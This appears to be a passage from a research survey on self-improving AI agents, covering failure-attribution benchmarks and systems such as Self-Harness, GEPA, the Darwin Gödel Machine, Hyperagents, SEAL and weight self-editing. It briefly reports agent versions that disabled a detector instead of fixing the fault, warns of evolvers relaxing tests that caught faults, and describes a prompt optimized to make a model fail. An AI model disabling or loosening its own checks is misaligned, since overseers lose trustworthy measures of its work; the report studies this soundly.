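Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for benchmarks in this field with Who&When, which contains 184 failed traces gathered from 127 systems of cooperating agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the tasks as questions that require web browsing, coding and reading files. A model had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. The researchers showed it the whole trace at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves to narrow down the location. The best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, an agent may act many times in one trace, and a model that picks the wrong step by the right agent still gets credit for the agent.

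*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with known causes. The researchers exactly replay a successful run up to a chosen step, insert one error, and let the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed traces from tasks in 26 existing benchmarks.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested general-purpose models on part of this collection and on two other benchmarks, AFTraj and Aegis. They also tried crude shortcuts that cannot compare one step with another. For the first three rows below, the shortcut was a simple classifier that looks at the words of each step in isolation. Aegis requires a judge to name every faulty agent and no others, and the shortcut there was to blame every agent. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

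| Failures | GPT-4.1 | Another model | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, 311 inserted errors in a text game | 58.8 | 57.2 (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100.0 |
| AFTraj, 108 inserted errors | 48.1 | 63.9 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 65.7 |
| AFTraj, 55 natural failures | 54.5 | 54.5 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 20.0 |
| Aegis, 600 conversations | 20.7 | not tested | 1.5 |

Inserted errors evidently leave clues to their location. In the text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped straight after the error in 310 of the 311 traces, because of how the benchmark's makers had resumed the run. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. General-purpose models lost at most 9, so they had not relied on the gap. But their accuracy fell by 42 to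 46 points when the agent's reasoning was removed, presumably because the mistake often appears there. An evolver that sees only a solver's actions would have much less evidence to use.

The two strongest models tested found the right step in a little over half of the natural failures, which are the best guide to what an evolver would face. With 55 cases, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The 14.2% figure from 2025 is based on different traces, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure progress. Xu and Gao did not test the most capable models of late 2026, which may well do better.

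Training a model specifically to find the causes of failures can help, even when the test doesn't share the training data's quirks. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures whose causes were identified by replaying runs or by inserting faults deliberately. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on Who&When, a benchmark that other researchers built. That result is more convincing than a near-perfect score on traces from the same source as the training data.

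### Running the code, and judging one's own work

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) compares reading the trace of a failed attempt with investigating the failure. Its system, AutoTriage, judges why attempts at software tasks failed, including whether the fault lay with the agent or with a defective task. The researchers tested three models with three levels of access: the text alone, the text and the files, and a sandbox where the model could also run code and tests. GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox came closest to human judgement, with a kappa of 0.833, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Human annotators reached 0.929 with one another.

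How much running code helped depended on the model. Weaker models tended to blame the task and defend the agent with plausible arguments instead of identifying its mistake. This bias would be dangerous in a framework like A-Evolve, where the evolver may edit the tests, because a biased evolver would leave a faulty tool alone and relax the test that had caught it.

Replaying an agent with something changed is different from running a test. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes WorkRover, which uses replay to repair faulty training environments. It replays a failure with different candidate repairs and keeps the smallest set that works. Compared with applying every proposed repair, this cut regressions on other tasks from 7.0% to 0.7%, but required about 1.7 times as much model use. Replay helped because it showed which repairs were unnecessary.

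A replay that inserts advice needs a further control, because any interruption might prompt an agent to reconsider. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the REFLECT method inserts a repair message into a saved conversation and compares the result with the results of inserting a placebo message and of inserting a repair at the wrong step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp surveyed several such methods and found that none measured how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

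A model diagnosing its own failure might recognise its own habits, or it might repeat the mistake while looking for it. One way to test this would be to give the same failed traces to the model that produced them and to another of equal ability. In a related experiment, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, placed identical wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from outside their own reasoning. The experiment tested whether models notice an error, not whether they can explain it, but it suggests that presenting the trace to the diagnosing model as someone else's work would be an easy precaution. Using a separate evolver does roughly that, even when it runs on the same model as the solver.

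### From the faulty step to the faulty component

Knowing that step 14 ruined a run does not tell the evolver what to edit. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes a guide that matches the evidence from a failure with a change and a way to test it. Four of its cases are:

| Evidence from the failure | Change to try | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The error recurs although the agent had the information it needed | Train the model | Keep the harness, and try new cases that call for the same decision |
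| Information was missing, cut short or hard to find | Change what the agent sees or how it searches | Keep the model, and check whether it finds the information and succeeds |
| The agent lost track of unfinished work after an interruption | Change the workflow or where it stores its progress | Resume from a saved point and check the unfinished parts |
| Replay shows that parts of a training environment are incompatible | Repair the environment | Check that the task runs and still has the same requirements |

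These are proposals, and the survey does not report how often they lead to the right component. The first two tests work like reruns for whole components, since each holds either the model or the harness fixed. Suppose an agent keeps getting the total of 400 invoices wrong. If giving it a calculator fixes the problem, the agent lacked a tool. If it already has a calculator but copies the wrong figures into it while the right ones are in view, another tool probably won't help, but training might.

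Failures caused by faulty tools are easy to blame on the model. Xu and colleagues cite a project by Mercor and SkyRL in which fixing the tools and the information they returned improved an agent before any training began. An evolver that started by changing the weights would have been training the model to adapt to faulty tools.

An agent can also fail because its instructions are defective or because it ignored sound ones. Zhou and colleagues describe two systems, AutoManual and EmbodiSkill, that distinguish these cases. A defective instruction needs rewriting, whereas an ignored one may need only a reminder to use it. Another system, Dynamo, edits written skills after reasoning errors and perception tools after perception errors. Zhou and colleagues warn that a system that misidentifies the cause can edit the wrong module.

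Sometimes the evidence fits several explanations equally well. *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents* (Chong, Xu et al., 2026) suggests keeping an alternative edit for each explanation and comparing the edits in tests, which is sensible if the tests take little time and compute.

### The Sports Agent's rule: attribute before updating

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) describes a system that makes these distinctions in a live product. Alibaba launched the product in June 2026 to answer questions about sports for users in mainland China. The original version had a mostly fixed configuration, and its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% over eight weeks as users' questions and the underlying data changed. The first design principle for the new version is to identify the cause of a failure before updating anything, and to investigate further when the cause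 is unclear.

When the system confirms a factual error, it establishes the correct answer from outside sources and asks the question again in new sessions. If the error recurs, the system checks which instructions the agent had received before it went wrong. In one case, the agent said the basketball player Kobe Bryant had won 920 regular-season games, but the correct figure was 836. Its database query had counted 84 games in which Bryant did not play. The guidance loaded before the query included a rule for excluding such games, so the agent had failed to follow a correct instruction. Chen and colleagues recommended new training examples for the model that writes the queries.

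Another answer named Daniel Gafford as the career leader in field-goal percentage, the share of shots that a player makes. The standard ranking includes only players who have made at least 2,000 shots, but the query required 2,000 attempts, so it included Gafford, who had made 1,660 of 2,364. With the right threshold, DeAndre Jordan came first. This time the guidance had never mentioned the threshold, so the recommendation was to add it to the relevant skill, a file of instructions for one type of task. The two queries had similarly faulty filters, and only the instructions loaded for each showed that they needed different repairs. In the Gafford case, the automated diagnosis established only that the query used the wrong column, and a supplementary inspection found that the guidance lacked the rule.

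To guard against explanations that merely sound right, the system must record the results it expects from both the original and the corrected query before it tests the correction. The comparison counts as evidence only if the original query reproduces the error and the corrected one gives the predicted answer. Even then, Chen and colleagues treat the result as limited support, because the correction may have changed more than one relevant thing.

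The system waits to propose an edit until enough distinct cases point to the same repair, so that it can separate recurrent faults from chance failures. A rule that would apply to every task also needs support from several types of question. Cases can accumulate over many days, so the system can keep track of infrequent faults. But even a serious fault may have to happen several times before the system proposes an edit.

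Another language model judged factual correctness on 500 questions, scoring the evolved product 86.3 and the original 75.8. In a separate test of 30 successive harness versions, the overall score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, with a peak of 89.5 in version 19. The evolved product in the 500-question comparison had both a retrained model and a new harness, and neither result measures how often the diagnoses were right.

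### Failures that no harness edit can reach

The Sports Agent makes no harness edit in three cases: the agent ignored an existing rule, a reasonable search found no usable data, or the evaluator's verdict contradicts the evidence. The first case is left alone because this system edits only prompts and skills. A system that could also edit code might make the query tool reject any count of a player's wins that lacks the filter for games played. Chen and colleagues allow for such a fix when they mention "execution constraints" as an alternative to training.

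Missing data is a firmer limit, because no instruction can supply a fact that none of the agent's sources contains. An edit can still change how the agent responds when a fact is missing. When a user asked about basketball player James Harden's visit to China, the agent reported that no information was available, then asserted that he had not travelled with his team. Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to require the agent to state what the evidence leaves open. That update, which also addressed other unsupported claims, raised the average score on held-out questions from 65.31 to 71.10.

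The cause may also be the state of the work that the agent takes over. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the software, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier fixes. The benchmark's makers attribute 48% of the later failures to damage from earlier fixes. A harness edit might prevent such damage in future projects, but somebody still has to repair the current software.

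When the evaluator is wrong, the agent may have nothing to fix. An edit that satisfies a mistaken evaluator makes the agent worse while raising its score. Rerunning the task won't expose the problem if the same evaluator judges the rerun.

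## How do agents edit their own instructions, tools and code?

Changing a few lines of text or code is often enough to fix a failure caused by the harness. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system in which a language model makes these changes to its own harness, without help from engineers or a stronger model. The model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed.

The starting harness is deliberately sparse, with a short system prompt, basic tools for handling files and running shell commands, and one configuration file that the model may edit. Labelled slots in that file hold instructions for starting a task, carrying it out, checking the result and recovering from errors. Other slots, such as those for subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) and a limit on tool calls, start empty or switched off. Lenat found that small labelled slots made edits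 to EURISKO's heuristics much less destructive, and the slots here serve a similar purpose.

### Sorting failures by mechanism

Each round starts with a run on the held-in tasks, whose traces the system may study. Every failed attempt gets a failure signature:

φ = (c, q, m)

Here c is the evaluator's reason for rejecting the attempt, such as a missing file, and q is how the agent's behaviour contributed to that rejection. The mechanism m is the general habit behind the behaviour, such as continuing to explore after finding the necessary information.

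Suppose three attempts run out of time before writing the required file. In two of them the agent kept exploring, and in the third it spent the whole time on one enormous download. The evaluator gives the same reason for all three failures, but the causes differ. An instruction to write the output early might fix the first two, while the third needs a rule about working in smaller steps.

Self-Harness groups two failures only if all three parts of their signatures match exactly. The matching is mechanical, but naming the mechanism requires judging the trace, which has all the difficulties of failure attribution. The paper's introduction attributes this analysis to the agent itself, but its method section attributes it to "the evaluation system". The experiments don't measure how often the signatures are right.

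Grouping failures protects against overreacting to a single slip, and so does waiting for several cases, as the Sports Agent does. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review such systems in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*. They warn that editors that reflect on one failure at a time tend to add rules against problems that never occurred, and that these editors' instruction files keep growing.

### Small proposals and a rule for accepting them

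The system ranks the groups by size and by how likely a harness edit is to help, then passes a summary to the model, which now acts as the proposer. The model runs in the same harness it is about to change. It receives the failure patterns, the slots it may edit, records of behaviour that already works, and summaries of earlier edits. It doesn't receive the raw traces, so it depends on the diagnosis much as A-Evolve's planner does. It may also skip a group that seems to reflect a hard task or a limit of the model.

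The model writes several proposals from the same evidence. They must differ in substance, for example by addressing different mechanisms or testing different ideas about the same one. Each proposal may change only what its idea requires. Every edit comes with an audit record that lists the failure pattern, the slot, the expected change in behaviour and anything that might get worse. A person can later compare this prediction with new traces. If the predicted change doesn't appear, the diagnosis was probably wrong, even if the score went up.

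Each proposal then gets its own trial on the held-in tasks and on held-out tasks, whose traces the proposer never sees. If Δᵢₙ and Δₒᵤₜ are the changes in the two pass rates, the system accepts the edit when

Δᵢₙ ≥ 0, Δₒᵤₜ ≥ 0 and max(Δᵢₙ, Δₒᵤₜ) > 0

Neither score may fall, and at least one must rise. The main experiments ran each harness twice on each of 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. The paper does not give the size of each split, but its percentages exactly fit 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks, or 86 and 42 attempts.

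One of the three models, MiniMax M2.5, began with 37 successes on the held-in tasks and 17 on the held-out tasks. A proposal that raised held-in successes to 45 but lowered held-out successes to 16 would fail the test, despite seven more successes overall. One that kept held-in successes at 37 and raised held-out successes to 18 would pass, although a single lucky attempt could account for the difference.

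When several proposals pass in the same round, the system merges them. The published pseudocode adopts the merged harness without first testing it. This is risky because edits that work separately can fail together, which Shah and Kathrotia list as a common problem in self-editing systems.

### Two edits and the failures behind them

One Terminal-Bench task asks for the number of tokens, the units of text that language models process, in part of a dataset. In the starting harness, MiniMax M2.5 found the information it needed but kept exploring the dataset and ran out of time before writing an answer. Its instruction for beginning a task was: "Start by inspecting the workspace and identifying the smallest relevant edit surface." This is reasonable advice for fixing a bug, but it doesn't mention producing an output.

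One edit added an instruction for the agent to identify the required output file and create a first version as early as possible. Another turned on a tool-call limit, which prompts the agent to change course after a long run of calls. In the edited harness, the agent found the right part of the dataset, computed the total, wrote it to the file and read the file back to check it.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, failed differently on a task that required a script to extract data from a compiled program. It wrote the script, but its attempts to overwrite and edit the file kept producing errors. It then deleted the script and stopped, so the evaluator had nothing to test. The starting harness already included instructions to examine errors and not to retry the same action blindly.

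The agent had ignored a sound instruction, so another general instruction might have achieved little. Instead, the model added middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools. After a tool error, this code inserts a message directing the agent back to the missing output. With the edited harness, the agent recreated the script, corrected it, checked the results and left the script in place. The researchers chose these before-and-after traces to illustrate how an edit can work, so the traces don't measure how often edits succeed.

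GLM-5, the remaining model, tended to lose changes to its settings between shell commands. It added an instruction to install tools so that they stay available across commands. All three models started with the same harness but ended with different ones.

### How much the edited harnesses improved

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on Terminal-Bench with the starting harness and with the final one.

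| Model | Held-in, 43 tasks | Held-out, 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |

The held-out gains are nine more successes out of 42 attempts for MiniMax M2.5 and six more for each of the others. If the attempts were independent, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points, so each gain is uncertain on its own.

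All three held-out scores rose, but the acceptance rule made this likely in advance by rejecting every proposal that lowers the held-out score. Some proposals that pass will merely have been lucky on those 42 attempts, so the rise is less reassuring than it would normally be. The system hides the held-out tasks from the proposer but uses them to choose between harnesses, so an untouched final test would require a further set of tasks that play no part in that choice.

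Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues in open-source Python software, and on 180 from AppWorld. They held out 33 of the SWE-bench tasks and 90 of the AppWorld tasks. Overall success rose by 3.5 to 22.0 percentage points on SWE-bench and by 10.3 to 40.6 on AppWorld.

GLM-5 made the largest gain, rising from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld with just two new rules. The first was to read every page of a list before changing any records, which is useful in any similar software. The second was to leave the answer blank when a task asked only for an action, which is closer to learning the benchmark's conventions. The paper does not separate their effects. Zeng and colleagues found that one added sentence could often recover most of a reported gain, which suggests that the second rule may account for much of the improvement here.

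### Who counts as the "self"?

Other systems differ in how much the editor can change. GEPA (2025) rewrites only prompts. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites a coding agent's code, and Hyperagents (2026) can also rewrite the procedure that produces its edits.

| System | Who diagnoses | Who writes the edit | What it may edit | How the editor is related to the edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
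| Self-Harness | The evaluation system | The agent's own model | One configuration file | Same model, same harness |
| GEPA | A reflection model | The reflection model | Prompts | Can be the same model in another role |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | OpenAI's o1 | The parent agent | The agent's code | The parent edits a copy of itself |
| Hyperagents | The parent's meta agent | The parent's meta agent | The code of both the task agent and the meta agent | Part of the same program, editing a copy of the whole |

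Shah and Kathrotia class the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system in which a model edits its own harness, but it relies partly on outside help. A separate model, o1, makes the diagnoses and takes no other part in the process. In one set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the test problems. The program was improving itself in those experiments, but different models ran it at different times.

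Most of the systems in Shah and Kathrotia's comparison use a separate coding model as the editor. Shah and Kathrotia recommend this for small models and for agents whose ordinary work isn't programming, since an agent that plans deliveries well may still write poor code. A capable coding model can edit its own harness, so developers don't have to maintain a second model.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts

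*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. It keeps a pool of versions of the system and revises one prompt at a time. It runs a version on a few tasks and collects the traces and scores, along with any explanation from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. A reflection model reads these and the current prompt, identifies what went wrong and writes a replacement prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

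In one system, a model had to write a second search query after reading the results of the first. Its original prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA expanded this into a page of guidance telling the model to search for what the first query had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

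GEPA chooses the next version to build on from those that score highest on at least one validation task. It removes any version that another dominates, then picks at random, with each remaining version's chance proportional to the number of tasks it leads. With nine tasks, a version that leads on eight would have an eight in nine chance of being picked, and one that leads only on the ninth would have a one in nine chance. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method gained an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the version with the best average score.

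Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 by rewriting its prompts. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights, reached 48.9, though it did better than GEPA on a set of competition mathematics problems. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Qwen3 8B also did the optimizing in these experiments, so even a small model could write useful prompts for itself.

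Agrawal and colleagues used separate test tasks for the final scores, which exposed a poor selection by a variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different lines of descent. With Qwen3 8B on IFBench, a test of following instructions, the variant returned a version that scored 28.2 on the test tasks, while the unmodified system scored 36.9. GEPA always returns the version with the best validation average, and the original system is in the pool, so the merged version must have scored at least as well as the original on the tasks used for selection. Self-Harness has no final test that would expose a similar mistake.

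The same process will optimize for any score, including a harmful one. When researchers rewarded GEPA for making GPT-5 Mini fail, it produced a prompt containing irrelevant facts about honey and the Nile. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied a placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving an answer.

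### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a family tree of agents

In 2025, Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison presented the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an early example of an agent that edits its own code. The same agent also solves programming problems. According to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it always builds on the best version so far, so it can get stuck if further progress requires a temporarily worse version.

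Their own system keeps an archive of all working versions, any of which can become a parent. The chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four working children, its weight drops to 0.1, which makes other agents more likely to be selected. A childless agent that solves only 20% of the tasks gets about 0.05, so even weak agents have some chance of selection.

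The first agent had a command line and an editor that could only view or replace entire files. In each round on SWE-bench, o1 examines a selected parent's code and the log of one task the parent failed, along with the hidden tests and their results. o1 is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a feature request that any programmer could carry out. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then builds the feature into a new version of its code. Self-Harness looks for a recurrent failure before it edits, whereas here o1 proposes a general feature based on a single failure, and the feature may not fix that failure.

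A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Two agents in the line that led to the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Self-Harness's acceptance rule would have rejected the first of these and ended the line there. The best agent could view part of a file, replace a chosen passage, and generate several solutions for another model call to compare.

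After 80 rounds, about two weeks and an estimated $22,000, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. This matched the best verified open-source agent in the 2025 comparison, though some commercial agents already scored higher. Failures on the same benchmark guided the edits, so the 50.0% isn't a held-out result. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

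The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, which is better evidence of a general improvement. The evidence that edits carry over to other models is mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot with the same model, the agent evolved on that benchmark scored 36.8%, only slightly above the starting agent's 35.6%.

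Two ablations, experiments that each remove one part of the system, help to explain the gain:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the unimproved first agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on the editor getting better at editing. The other 11 points may come from that improvement, but the comparison doesn't hold spending constant, because each ablation cost only about $10,000, less than the full run.

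Removing the archive did far more damage. Only about half of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with a third in both ablations. Without an archive, a bad edit that leaves the agent working becomes the starting point for all later edits. Another variant, which always built on the highest scorer as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does, reached 39.7% on SWE-bench.

In a separate experiment, some versions of the agent disabled a detector instead of fixing the fault it measured, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. Sakana AI is one of the organisations behind the project.

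Ren and colleagues group it with several related systems. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself during a task.

### Hyperagents: editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the step that turns a failure into a feature request, and the system can't change that step. This matters less for a coding agent than for one that reviews research papers, because getting better at coding, unlike getting better at reviewing, also makes an agent better at editing itself.

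*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the ordinary work. The meta agent reads the results of earlier versions and may change any part of the code, including its own. In the main experiments, it cannot change the model's weights, the evaluation or the rule for choosing which earlier version to modify next.

The researchers tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

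| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the versions that lacked one of its parts. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that it replaced the researchers' adaptation work without necessarily improving on it. The zeros for paper review also exaggerate the gain. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the right one.

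The meta agent developed tools for its own work that the researchers had not supplied, including a record of every version's scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one memory entry, it noted that version 55 was 63% accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, while version 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. In a later entry, it noted that an attempt to correct the problem had gone too far, and the newest version accepted 94% of papers. It then planned stricter criteria for rejection and set a target of 62–64% accuracy with 55–65% of papers rejected. The meta agent had diagnosed a failure and set an explicit objective for the next update, although nobody had built separate functions for these steps.

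Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improved meta agents were useful on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. With the original meta agent, the score stayed at zero. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.630. Transferring only their meta agents gave a score of 0.620, while transferring only their task agents raised the score by 0.100.

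The meta agents had evidently learned something general about improving other programs. Part of what they learned may be fairly simple. The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so a meta agent that had learned to check the format would gain a lot at once. The advantage also shrank over time. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a statistically significant difference.

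### Repairs that many systems discover

Shah and Kathrotia find that self-editing systems repeatedly make the same few kinds of repair. The most valuable is usually a check that the agent must complete before declaring a task finished, such as running the tests or confirming that the output exists. Other repairs interrupt repeated failures, preserve settings between commands, or restart an agent that has stopped without acting. Agents that operate desktop software often gain a check that a click changed the screen.

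Shah and Kathrotia report that when small models repeat failed commands or lose track of their work, extra instructions often make matters worse, but code that detects the problem does reliably help, as Qwen3.5's middleware did. When an instruction is appropriate, a short prohibition tends to work better than a detailed procedure, which makes the agent rigid when a task departs from the expected pattern. Editing every part of a harness at once is also risky. In one experiment Shah and Kathrotia cite, it led to worse results on held-out tasks than leaving the starting harness unchanged.

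An experienced engineer would have included many of these repairs from the start. Self-Harness, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents all begin with deliberately simple agents, which leaves many obvious improvements to find. In one experiment, Hyperagents instead started with ProofAutoGrader, a mathematics grader that other researchers had designed by hand. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a much smaller gain than Hyperagents achieved when it started with an agent that could not yet format its answers.

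## Can a model plan edits to its own weights?

Self-Harness could add one instruction to a file to help an agent that never wrote its output. A model's weights contain no such instruction. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the hidden state by large matrices of weights and adds the result back to it. A habit such as checking the answer depends on many weights, and each of those weights also affects other behaviour.

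A local change can therefore spread. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model with random noise. The rows hold about 139,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the total, but every later layer works with their output. The model's score on 24 easy mathematics problems fell from 69.8% to zero. It still scored 66.7% with noise about a third as strong, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. People can't read the new weights as they would a changed line of code, so someone usually has to run the model to find out what they do.

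### SEAL: writing the training data

A system can edit its weights without handling them individually by choosing what to train on and letting a standard algorithm change the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this. Given a passage about a medieval battle, for example, the model writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from the passage. The algorithm trains a copy of the model on the passage and those statements, and the copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. In other tasks, a self-edit also sets details of the training, such as how far each step may move the weights.

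An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and a separate copy of the model trains on each self-edit. For each passage, the original model then trains on the self-edit whose copy scored best, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.

The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%, while adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the score reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% with statements written by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

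In this experiment, the researchers decide what the model needs to learn by choosing the passage, so SEAL doesn't diagnose a weakness itself. The model improves by trying many self-edits and imitating the ones that work, which takes a lot of computation. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 takes two to three hours if the tests run one after another.

People wrote SEAL's request, which asked the model to list a passage's implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model write its own request and choose some of the training settings. The model's best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written request, which was to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. The model's proposals also soon became very similar to one another.

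### SIA: choosing between the harness and the weights

SEAL can't choose a better tool over training. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with that kind of choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "Feedback-Agent", reads the full traces of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and either rewrites that model's harness or starts a training run to change its weights.

The Feedback-Agent can edit the harness or train the model at any step, but in all three reported tasks it began with the harness and switched to training when the score stopped rising. It then chose a training method to suit the pattern of rewards. For example, most attempts to write fast GPU code failed, so it used a method that gives the most influence to the rare good attempts.

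| Task | Starting harness | Best result from harness edits | After training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in a Chinese criminal case | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a GPU program, in microseconds | about 14,000 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Restoring missing gene-activity data, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

A score can stall because the model lacks some skill or because the Feedback-Agent has run out of good ideas for the harness, so a stall is weak evidence that the weights are at fault. The second explanation seems to fit the gene-activity task. After training, the model added two lines of code that rounded its estimates to non-negative whole numbers, since the data are counts. Hebbar and colleagues treat this as knowledge that only training supplied, but a harness edit could easily have included the same two lines.

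The 70.1% on the legal task is not a held-out score. The model was learning to write classification programs, and according to the paper, those programs ran on the test cases during training.

SIA plans its weight updates to some extent, since it decides when and how to train. But it doesn't have to specify the weakness that training should fix. The training algorithm finds the new weights by reinforcing whichever attempts score well.

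### Self-Rewriting: changing the numbers directly

In November 2026, several groups reported that language models can edit weights without a training algorithm. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the original study, in which Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B. This small model often repeated itself until it reached its token limit. Astra traced the repetition to one pattern in the hidden state and weakened that pattern by changing 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

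Fan and colleagues then tested whether a model could do this to itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to 256 practice problems, a Python session for reading and changing its weights, and 20 chances to run itself on batches of problems or inspect its hidden states. The software blocked gradients, which training algorithms use to calculate whether to raise or lower each weight.

In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers hit the token limit, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, and tried to weaken the difference in late layers, where it was largest. Tests showed that these edits did harm, so the model moved to layer 8. There it averaged the hidden states from 20 answers of each kind, took the direction u from one average to the other,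 and changed two matrices by the rule

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

This reduces the matrix W's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, an output of 10 units along u and 3 units at right angles to it becomes 9.5 and 3. On 490 unseen problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

This was a goal-directed edit, based on a diagnosis and designed to reduce a measured difference. But the researchers contributed part of the plan. They told the model to study its unfinished answers, find the components responsible and test changes at several strengths, and they gave it a function for weakening a direction.

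### Eight sessions and a gain of 6.6 points

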